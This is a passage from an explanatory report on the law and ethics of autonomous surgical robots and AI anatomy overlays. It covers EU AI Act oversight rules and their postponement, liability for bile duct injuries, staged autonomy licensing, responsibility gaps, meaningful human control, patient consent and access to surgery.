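Article 14 does not forbid autonomous action. It requires oversight to match a system's risks and level of autonomy, which implies that some systems will be autonomous. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the only use for which it requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and normally two people must do so. It has no similar requirement for a surgeon to confirm each cut. Article 14 is therefore closest to the human-veto rule.

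A notified body could still demand more for a particular robot. If surgeons can't react quickly enough to prevent a wrong cut, watching the robot isn't effective oversight, and the company might have to make the robot wait for a surgeon's approval before cutting.

The requirement for a safe state is harder to meet in surgery than in a factory. Stopping a robot arm on an assembly line usually makes it safe, but stopping a surgical robot with its scissors half closed on an artery does not. Depending on the moment, the safe response might be to hold still, open the jaws or keep pressing on a vessel.

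*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that ticking off a checklist, with items such as a stop button and adequate training, may not reduce the risk. Companies may still be tempted to treat Article 14 this way. A better test would be to have surgeons supervise a simulated robot that goes wrong at unannounced moments, and count how many stop it before it does damage.

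The Act may also exclude some autonomous robots, because it isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. A robot that mills bone along a fixed path could therefore fall outside Article 14, even though the article covers an overlay that moves nothing.

### The 2026 Omnibus

The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to medical devices yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. The trade association MedTech Europe says in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* that the postponement reflects one of its key recommendations.

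Trade associations had asked for the AI requirements to apply to medical devices only through device law, and the European Parliament proposed a similar change, according to Taylor Wessing. The Omnibus made that change for machinery but not for medical devices, so device manufacturers will have to comply with both laws.

The overlap between EU medical device law and the AI Act may shrink. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that the matching AI Act requirements can be limited. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical devices and limit how far the AI Act applies to them.

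The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A feature that only provides convenience or assists the user no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. The change is unlikely to exempt anatomy overlays. An overlay sold as a separate program is itself a medical device, so it doesn't need to be a safety component to be covered. One built into a robot would probably still count as a safety component, because a wrong label can injure a patient.

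Under a transitional rule, a company that has sold even one unit of a model in the EU before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the AI Act's new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A robot launched in July 2028 could avoid Article 14, which requires human oversight, for years, while an identical one launched that September would have to comply. The rule also gives companies a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that would make the robot safer. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, though it is arguable whether a public hospital counts as a public authority. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply to robots covered by the transitional rule.

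### Harms too rare for a premarket test

Reviews before sale cannot reliably find rare harms. If a robot causes a particular injury in one of every 2,000 operations and the company tests it on 300 patients, the chance that at least one of them has the injury is 1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰, or about 14%. Over 20,000 operations, the robot would cause ten such injuries on average.

Regulators therefore also require monitoring after a device goes on sale. In the US, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the FDA can order follow-up studies of some devices. EU manufacturers must collect safety data for as long as a device is in use. Monitoring reasonably answers the objection only if someone counts the operations as well as the injuries, which nobody did publicly for TruDi. Relying on monitoring also exposes the first patients to risks that nobody has measured.

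### One injury, two lawsuits

When a patient is injured, a court may have to decide who pays. For example, a surgeon using an AI overlay during a gallbladder operation might cut the main bile duct, either because the overlay labelled it as the cystic duct and the surgeon believed the label, or because the overlay correctly marked it as dangerous but the surgeon was convinced that the software was wrong.

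| Who may be sued | Surgeon followed a wrong overlay | Surgeon ignored a correct overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Liable if a reasonable surgeon would have checked the duct independently | Liable if a reasonable surgeon would have stopped to check |
| Hospital | Often liable for an employed surgeon's negligence, and for its own mistakes in choosing the software or training staff | The same, and possibly for tolerating surgeons who routinely ignored warnings |
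| Software company | Liable if a defect in the overlay contributed to the injury | Probably not liable, unless the warning was unclear or false alarms were very common |

In the US, a patient claiming malpractice must prove that the surgeon fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the injury. The overlay doesn't replace the critical view of safety, so a surgeon who clipped the duct without obtaining that view would have a poor defence, whatever colour the software displayed. But if the surgeon had taken all the usual precautions and the anatomy was deceptive, the surgeon may not have been negligent. The patient would then have to seek compensation from the company.

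A product liability claim against the company would usually allege a defective design or inadequate warnings. The patient would face several difficulties. American courts have disagreed about whether software on its own is a product. In many states, the company has to warn only the surgeon. The company could also argue that the surgeon would have cut the duct anyway, since surgeons made this mistake long before overlays existed.

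The FDA route also affects whether an injured patient can sue. Federal law blocks most state-law claims that a device should have been safer if the device went through premarket approval, the stricter review. It generally doesn't block them for 510(k) devices, because the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that a comparison with an older device is not a federal safety requirement of the same kind. A patient injured by a 510(k)-cleared overlay could therefore have more room to sue than one injured by a robot with premarket approval.

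In the second version, a video of the warning on the screen would be strong evidence against the surgeon. The surgeon might reply that most warnings were false, as in the earlier example, where only one in 18 was correct. The patient could use the same figure to argue that the company had designed a warning nobody would heed.

If courts treated every override that went wrong as negligence, surgeons would have a reason to obey an AI overlay they doubted, while blaming them only for following bad advice would give them a reason to switch it off. Courts can avoid both problems by asking whether the surgeon checked the duct properly, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the surgeon agreed with the software.

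### The EU's new product liability directive

National law governs malpractice in the EU. The Commission proposed common rules for negligence claims involving AI but withdrew them in 2025. The EU does have common rules on product liability, and Directive (EU) 2024/2853 updates them for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers products sold earlier.

The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. A patient injured because an overlay misled the surgeon would have to prove that the overlay was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. The court would ask whether the overlay was as safe as people are entitled to expect. It would consider the software's ability to keep learning after sale and, if the product is meant to prevent harm, any failure to prevent it. One wrong label might not be enough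 to prove a defect, since people can't reasonably expect an overlay to be right every time.

The directive also helps patients get evidence. Ralph's lawyers in Texas failed to get testimony from Acclarent before suing. Under the directive, a patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

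If the overlay was defective, the company would owe the patient full damages even if the surgeon was also careless. It could then try to recover part of the money from the surgeon or the hospital under national law.

In most member states, the company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence might work for an extremely rare arrangement of ducts, but it would be hard to sustain for inflamed gallbladders that the developers had deliberately left out of their data.

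The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2011 that a hospital that merely uses a defective device isn't its manufacturer. The case involved a boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery in France. However, the court allowed France to keep a national rule that makes public hospitals liable even when they aren't at fault. Under the new directive, a hospital that substantially modified an overlay, for example by retraining it without the company's involvement, could become liable as a manufacturer.

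If the surgeon ignored a correct overlay, the directive would do little to help the patient sue the company, because the product worked. The claim would be against the surgeon or the hospital.

### Proposals to cap autonomy or license it in stages

Some researchers want limits that current law doesn't set. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose separating what a robot can do from what it has permission to do. Each permission would cover one robot, one type of task and one site, so a robot allowed to work alone in a warehouse would need a new permission in a hospital.

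Under the proposal's strict cap for medicine, a robot could only assist with clinical actions on the body, as an instrument under continuous supervision by authorised staff. This would rule out the way SRT-H works. It would also seem to rule out the TSolution One and the AquaBeam, which the FDA has already allowed onto the market. Eide and Holt justify their caps on physical contact partly with research about care robots, which is weak support for banning bone-milling robots that have been used for years.

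For less intimate tasks, a robot would earn autonomy in stages. As an illustration, a robot that works near people in an institution would first need:

- at least 400 hours of supervised work on the task at that site
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of its behaviour
- the correct fallback response to at least 98% of problems
- no unresolved incident involving a near miss or an injury

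A robot that later fell below the standard would automatically lose a level of autonomy. Robots that keep learning on site would have a lower maximum level, because their behavior may change after supervisors assess them.

The idea resembles the training of surgeons, who operate under supervision before they operate alone. It would also produce much more evidence than most premarket tests. In 400 hours, SRT-H could repeat its clipping and cutting phase 4,800 times at five minutes each, compared with eight times in its published test.

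But the thresholds are less demanding than they look. The limit allows one intervention in 400 hours, but a robot with one intervention in that time could have a true rate of up to about 1.2 per 100 hours (a one-sided 95% bound), nearly five times the limit. A supervisor who trusts the robot too much will also intervene less often, which makes the robot look ready for more autonomy when it may not be. Independent reviewers could reduce this problem by checking the recordings for errors that the supervisor missed.

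Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated the numbers in their preprint. Their company, Wybe Labs, developed two of the scheme's three parts, so it has an interest in regulators adopting them.

Surgeons, engineers and funding agencies at a workshop in Indianapolis in December 2025 favoured a looser approach, in which robots take over one task at a time under a surgeon's supervision. *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* (Wachs, 2026) reports that participants expected robots to cut bone, place needles and stitch along a set path first, and to dissect soft tissue and control bleeding much later.

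Whichever approach regulators choose, they will need an agreed way to measure how well a robot operates. The workshop's participants identified the lack of standard benchmarks as a major obstacle and concluded that certifying fully autonomous surgery in the field is impractical without such benchmarks. They also expected the public to judge robots more harshly than people, so one visible failure could lead to the rejection of a robot with a better record than surgeons.

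## Moral objections to machines that decide in surgery

Using a surgical robot could be morally wrong even if the robot met every legal requirement. Critics argue that nobody would be responsible for its mistakes, that no person would really control it, and that patients could not properly consent to something nobody can explain. Supporters also argue on moral grounds, saying that a ban would harm people who have no surgeon.

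An invented case can help test the arguments about responsibility and control. A robot is clipping and cutting the cystic duct during a gallbladder removal while a surgeon watches with a finger on the stop button. The scissors turn towards the main bile duct. The screen then shows for the first time that the robot has chosen the wrong duct, and pressing the button would still prevent the injury. The surgeon doesn't press it, and two seconds later the scissors close. No part of the robot had broken, and the surgeon was paying attention.

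### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a machine for which no person seems fairly to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines. The manual tells the operator how the machine will behave. If it behaves that way, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Machines that learn upset this arrangement:

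1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person knows enough about its behaviour and has enough control over it.
2. Nobody can sufficiently predict or control some machines that learn, because their behaviour comes from data and experience instead of from rules that a programmer wrote.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm these machines do.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, so nobody could have predicted the delay.

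Matthias thought avoiding such machines was unrealistic and did not recommend it. The argument counts against surgical robots only if it is also wrong to use a machine when nobody would be responsible for the harm it did. Philosophers disagree about this. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, agree with Christian List that people should accept new kinds of AI only if the responsibility gaps can be filled. They cite Simpson and Müller for the opposite view, that a gap is tolerable if the benefits are large enough.

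People already accept some medical harm for which nobody is to blame. A patient can die from an allergic reaction to a drug that the doctor had every reason to give. A gap in responsibility for harm caused by a surgical robot is therefore a drawback to weigh against the robot's benefits, and only a very large gap would justify banning a robot that prevented many injuries.

The second premise is also weaker for surgical robots than for the lift. If developers stop training a robot before they sell it, they can test the same software on thousands of recorded or simulated operations. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well doesn't rule out an error by a particular lift. But people are often responsible for risks that they know only as statistics. A company that knows its robot turns to the wrong duct in one of every 5,000 operations can't predict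 which patient will be injured, but it is responsible for deciding whether to sell the robot and whether to make the robot pause before each cut.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

The most practical reply to the responsibility gap is that people can agree beforehand to answer for what the machine does. Lang and colleagues propose sharing this out among those who build and use medical AI. They distinguish four responsibilities, which would apply to the duct case as follows:

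| Responsibility | Who would accept it | What it would mean in the duct case |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating errors | Developers and their company | Finding out beforehand when the robot might turn to the wrong duct |
| Correcting errors | Developers and their company | Changing the robot so that it doesn't injure another patient in the same way |
| Explaining | Hospital and staff | Telling the patient how the robot works and why it might choose a particular duct |
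| Answering for past harm | Hospital and staff | Admitting the injury, apologising and arranging repair and compensation |

The paper argues that people should accept these duties even if the injury wasn't their fault, because they chose to build or use a system whose reasoning nobody can follow, knowing it would sometimes be wrong. It also uses the philosopher Maximilian Kiener's idea that a person can take on responsibility just by declaring it, much as a promise creates an obligation.

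If a hospital's director signs a statement accepting responsibility for all of a surgical robot's errors, the director must explain, apologise and pay when the robot injures a patient. But the director is no more to blame for the injury than a man who agrees to repay his brother's loan is to blame for his brother's spending. The statement therefore leaves open whether anyone deserves blame. Injured patients probably need the explanation, apology and payment more than they need someone to blame, although some will also want to know that somebody did wrong.

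A more serious weakness is that the proposal relies on someone volunteering to accept responsibility. Lang and colleagues regard refusing as wrong but not blameworthy, which gives a company facing a lawsuit little reason to accept. Regulators could make acceptance a condition of selling the robot, and hospitals could make it a condition of buying one. Liability law already forces companies and hospitals to accept part of the responsibility.

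In the later *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the real problem is an abundance of responsible people. In the duct case, for example, engineers chose how fast the scissors would move, managers decided to sell the robot without a pause before the cut, the hospital bought it, and the surgeon agreed to supervise it. Each can blame the others. An advance agreement is especially useful here because it settles who must answer to the patient first.

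### Blaming the nearest person

People may also put all the blame on whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

Her examples include the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and Uber's system had disabled the vehicle's factory-fitted automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided that the company was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking down before the crash, but she had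 no control over the decision to disable the automatic braking.

In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made a fault worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level, and the reading operators used instead was misleading. News reports nonetheless focused on human error.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses while showing its operators that it had not delivered the dose. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident gets immediate publicity and when they could see that something was wrong.

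Both would probably be true of the duct case. A recording would show the scissors turning and the surgeon's finger resting on the button for two seconds without pressing it. Viewers who knew the outcome would find the error obvious. But in the randomised test with 150 surgeons, most of those with the overlay did not click during the routine ureter injury, although it lasted ten seconds and they were watching for injuries. The task was different, so the result doesn't show how often surgeons would stop a robot, but it makes it doubtful that most competent surgeons would have pressed the button in time.

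Agreeing to supervise a robot can oblige a surgeon to watch carefully and react as quickly as a competent person can, but no faster. This limit applies even if, as a defender of the robot could say, the surgeon's agreement to supervise included agreeing to stop it. If the surgeon had been reading a message, it would be fair to blame the surgeon for not watching, though watching might not have saved the duct.

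Elish describes a similar problem in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, only the pilot has officially failed. A surgical robot's manufacturer could use the same defence by pointing out that the stop button worked.

Her argument also shows why accepting responsibility beforehand is risky. A hospital could require surgeons to sign a form accepting responsibility for everything the robot did. This would formally fill the responsibility gap, but by creating a moral crumple zone. In *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, Wiliński and Ranisch likewise treat AI in care and surgery as a challenge to existing ways of holding people accountable, because staff can't always fairly be held responsible.

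In the duct case, the surgeon owes the patient honesty and help with the repair, but most of the responsibility belongs to the people who let the robot make an irreversible cut within two seconds of its first visible error. They had months to consider that interval and could have lengthened it, so the responsibility gap is smaller than it first seems. A true gap would be more likely if the developers had tested the robot thoroughly and made it pause for approval, and the surgeon had approved the cut after looking carefully at misleading anatomy. Misleading anatomy already leads surgeons to cause such injuries without a robot.

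### Meaningful human control

If a stop button is not enough, what kind of control would be? The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners wanted people to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give it two conditions:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
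- **Tracing:** It is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. On the usual reading, this person has to understand what the system can do and accept that they are responsible for it.

Neither condition requires a person to command each action, but a person's presence is not enough to satisfy them. Someone who just presses a button when a light comes on may have too little information to control anything, or may be able to influence only unimportant parts of the process.

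The robot in the duct case fails the tracking condition. Surgeons have an overwhelming reason not to cut a duct before they know which one it is, and the robot's behaviour did not reflect that reason. Requiring the robot to hold still until a surgeon confirmed the duct would have fixed this, but a faster stop button would not. Whether the tracing condition is met depends on what the people involved knew. If the developers understood that two seconds was too short for a surgeon to react, the cut can be traced to them. If nobody had considered the reaction time, the tracing condition fails too.

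Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, apply the idea to surgery. They argue that the control people need depends on what the robot does, where in the body it does it, and how it acquired the skill. A learned skill used on soft tissue therefore calls for closer control than a programmed cut in bone. Combining their argument with the two conditions gives roughly the following requirements:

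| Type of robot | Control that people need | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated (level 1) | The surgeon directs every movement | Software resists the surgeon's hand at a boundary it has put in the wrong place |
| Follows a plan (levels 2 and 3) | The surgeon approves the plan and checks that it still fits the patient | The robot cuts accurately in the wrong position |
| Makes choices during the operation (level 4) | The surgeon sets limits and approves irreversible steps | The robot cuts before the surgeon can assess its choice |

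Some robots have the boundary described in the first row, and the arm pushes back when the surgeon tries to enter a forbidden region. In simpler systems the surgeon marks the region, but researchers are developing software that generates it automatically or learns it from experts. Even a robot that never moves by itself could then depend on software to determine where the surgeon may cut.

Researchers can also measure how closely a robot follows a person's choice. When Haworth and colleagues showed one of their suturing models the entry point a person had marked, the needle entered 1.0 mm from it on average, compared with 3.9 mm when they didn't. The person therefore had real control over where the stitch went, but the robot still got the needle through both sides of the wound in only six of ten attempts.

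Human control is harder to preserve when the robot can do something the surgeon can't. Ficuciello and colleagues discuss microsurgery, such as reattaching a severed finger, which takes surgeons to the limits of human precision. If a robot could join vessels too small for any human hand, a surgeon could stop it but could not finish the operation. They also argue that in some emergencies, people may have to give up meaningful control for the patient's benefit and let the robot act with no way to override it. *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024) returns to the conflict between control and benefit in both fields.

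This concession may be larger than necessary. A surgeon who decides beforehand to let a robot close a torn artery faster than a human could gives up control of each movement, but the decision to use the robot can still be traced to the surgeon. The ground-collision system on fighter jets works similarly, and a conscious pilot can still override it. Removing the surgeon's override would make sense only if good evidence showed that surgeons' interventions did more harm than good, and no robot has been tested in enough emergencies to provide that evidence.

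Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the Holy See, make a more absolute objection, that it is wrong in principle for a machine to control whether a person lives or dies, however well it performs. A robot holding scissors next to an artery may also have that control, but it exists to help a patient who can agree to its use, while a weapon is meant to harm people who haven't agreed to it. Someone who still objects to a machine's involvement has a good reason to refuse it, but needs another argument for denying it to a patient who wants it.

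### Consent and refusal

Patients have a right to decide what happens to their bodies, and they can exercise it only if they know the facts that matter to their choice. Many care whether a person or a machine will choose where to cut, so surgeons should tell patients about the machine's role and respect a refusal. The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a similar right to refuse AI that diagnoses patients or plans their treatment. Their reasons include the risk of bias, the difficulty of understanding such systems, and reasonable worries about how AI will affect health care and society.

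Saying that "a robot will assist" would not be enough, because the same words describe a teleoperated da Vinci. For a robot that makes choices, the patient would need to know:

- which choices the robot makes and which the surgeon makes
- how many patients it has treated, with what results, and whether their condition was similar
- whether the surgeon can stop it in time and finish the operation without it
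- what the alternatives are, including their risks

The surgeon should also tell the patient that a new method may have unknown risks, as Germany's highest civil court required in the ROBODOC case. The surgeon doesn't need to explain neural networks in detail. A patient who consents to a robot's known risks hasn't consented to careless design, so the patient in the duct case could still complain that the robot should have paused.

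A competent adult can refuse a treatment for any reason, including one the surgeon considers foolish, so a patient may refuse a robot's decisions even if a human's are riskier. Some Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, refuse blood transfusions at the risk of their lives, and some surgeons agree to operate on them without blood. But the right to refuse the robot does not oblige a particular surgeon to operate by hand. If the manual operation were only slightly more dangerous, a hospital that offered it to others would have little reason to deny it. If it were far more dangerous, a surgeon could decline to perform it, as surgeons do with other operations they think will do too much harm.

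The strongest case for refusal therefore supports a choice for each patient, which is very different from a ban. Suppose that 10,000 people need their gallbladders removed, that the robot injures the main bile duct in one operation per 1,000 and surgeons do so in three, and that 3,000 of the patients prefer a surgeon:

| Rule (invented numbers) | Injuries with the robot | Injuries with a surgeon | Total |
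|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the robot | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Each patient chooses | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Robot for everyone | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Letting patients choose leads to six more injuries than using the robot for everyone, but those six happen to people who accepted a higher risk. Banning the robot leads to 14 more injuries than letting patients choose, and all 14 happen to people who would have picked the robot.

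If a robot is more dangerous than surgeons, regulators should keep it off the market whatever patients say they want, because patients can't test it themselves and advertisements are a poor basis for choosing. Regulators can do this and still respect patients' choices, but a permanent ban on all robots that make decisions is much harder to reconcile with that respect.

A right to choose also costs money. If most patients preferred the robot, hospitals would have to keep enough surgeons in practice for the minority, and those surgeons would do fewer operations. Some hospitals might eventually have nobody who could do the operation well by hand, so their patients would have to accept the robot or travel to another hospital. Patients who arrive unconscious can't choose. Until the robot has a good record, a surgeon is the safer default for them, if one is available.

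### Acting on an output nobody can explain

Another objection is that surgeons should be able to give reasons for what they do to a patient, but can't if they follow a system whose reasoning nobody understands. Berman Chan holds a version of this view about diagnosis and treatment recommendations. Lang and colleagues cite Ryan Felder for the related point that a patient's consent may not be fully informed if the patient asks how the team reached a recommendation and nobody can explain it.

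Alex London gives the best reply to the objection that doctors shouldn't rely on software they can't fully explain. Experienced doctors often judge a patient's condition from an overall impression that they can't fully put into words. They also prescribe drugs whose workings they don't exactly understand. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since the 1840s, though scientists still don't completely understand how these make people unconscious. If good results are enough to justify relying on such drugs and impressions, they should be enough for software too.

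Lang and colleagues object that this reply assumes the obscurity of doctors' own judgement is acceptable. They are right that one unexplained judgement doesn't excuse another. A surgeon's intuition also differs from a network's output in practical ways. A colleague can ask a surgeon what looks odd, and the surgeon can point to the tissue or admit to being unsure. Surgeons make different mistakes from one another, whereas every copy of a program may make the same one.

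But explanations can also mislead, because a surgeon can explain a choice and still be wrong. In the bile duct injuries that Way and colleagues studied, many surgeons could have clearly explained why they were cutting what they thought was the cystic duct, when it was the main bile duct.

A surgeon needs a justification for relying on the software's output, which is different from an explanation of how the software produced it. "This system was right in 98% of operations like yours" would be a justification, provided that the figure came from good tests and the patient was similar to those in the tests. An explanation would help most in checking that similarity. For example, a surgeon who knew that the network recognised ducts mainly by the lighting at one hospital would stop relying on it elsewhere.

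Explanations also help people correct mistakes. Lang and colleagues describe a Google system that did better than US radiologists on average at finding breast cancer, yet missed a cancer that all six radiologists in the test had found. Without knowing why the system missed it, its developers could retrain it on more images but couldn't be sure they had removed the cause.

It therefore seems reasonable for a surgeon to act on a system's unexplained output if tests have shown that the system is reliable for similar patients and the surgeon can independently check any dangerous step. If no check is possible, the evidence of reliability needs to be much stronger, and the patient should know that the surgeon is relying on the system.

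### What patients say they want

Surveys show what patients would want to know and might refuse, though they can't settle whether a machine should be allowed to decide. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 40% said they would want AI-based robots used in their own surgery and 59% said they would not. But 65% would want AI used to screen them for skin cancer, where it would advise but not operate. In the same survey, 57% expected the use of AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations to worsen patients' personal connection with their doctors.

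These answers are almost four years old, and most of the respondents had probably never had to consider such an operation. People seem more willing when asked about a specific operation that their surgeon recommends. In the survey about robotic placement of hearing implants, few patients expected to refuse if their surgeon recommended it. The two surveys covered different people and different operations, so the difference in their results doesn't measure the effect of a recommendation. But if patients agree mainly because they trust the surgeon, the surgeon has to know the robot's record well enough to deserve that trust.

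Doctors worry that they will lose skills by relying on AI. That loss would also affect consent, because a patient can choose a human decision only while surgeons remain good at making one.

### People who have no surgeon

The main moral argument against a ban concerns people who can't get surgery. The Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated in 2015 that five billion people lacked access to safe, affordable surgery and anaesthesia when they needed it. It estimated that low- and middle-income countries needed 143 million more operations a year, at a time when surgeons worldwide were performing about 313 million. Only 6% of those took place in the poorest countries, where more than a third of the world's people lived. If robots could do some of the missing operations, a rule that a surgeon must make every choice would leave those patients without surgery.

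Matthias anticipated part of this argument in 2004, when he discussed software meant to diagnose lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis would defeat the software's purpose. Ficuciello and colleagues make a milder version of the argument about microsurgery, where demand is growing and few surgeons have the necessary skill.

The same robot could be wrong for one patient and right for another. Suppose a condition kills 100 of every 1,000 untreated patients, 5 of every 1,000 treated by a surgeon, and 20 of every 1,000 treated by a robot. A patient with a surgeon nearby should avoid the robot, but for a patient who would otherwise go untreated, the robot cuts the risk of death by four-fifths.

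The Lancet Commission judged a hospital's surgical capacity by whether it could perform caesarean sections, open the abdomen, and treat open fractures. No autonomous robot tested so far can do any of these from start to finish. The SRT-H robot began only after people had prepared the organ. Robotic surgery would also require an anaesthetist, blood, sterile equipment and reliable electricity, which a remote hospital may lack. Some countries have expanded access to surgery by training clinicians who are not doctors to perform common operations such as caesareans. Spending money on robots could delay such programmes.

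Critics add that poor patients would receive the untested robots. Companies might find it easier to sell an unproven robot in a country with weak regulation, collect data from its patients, and then sell the improved version to rich hospitals. Those first patients would bear most of the risk and might never be able to afford the improved version. Their consent would also be doubtful, since a person whose only alternative is no treatment may agree to almost anything.

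A robot developed in a well-equipped laboratory could also fail more often in a rural hospital, which would have nobody to take over. The suturing robot of Haworth and colleagues failed more often under new lighting.

This is a strong objection to testing robots first on people without access to surgeons, but it doesn't justify keeping a proven robot from them. Developers could start in hospitals where a surgeon is ready to finish the operation, then repeat the tests in places that lack surgeons, with local regulators in charge. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on medical research ethics, says that research on vulnerable groups should respond to their health needs and that they should stand to benefit from the results. A company making the access argument could show it was sincere by agreeing, before the first trial, to supply and maintain the robot at a price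 that hospitals without surgeons could pay.
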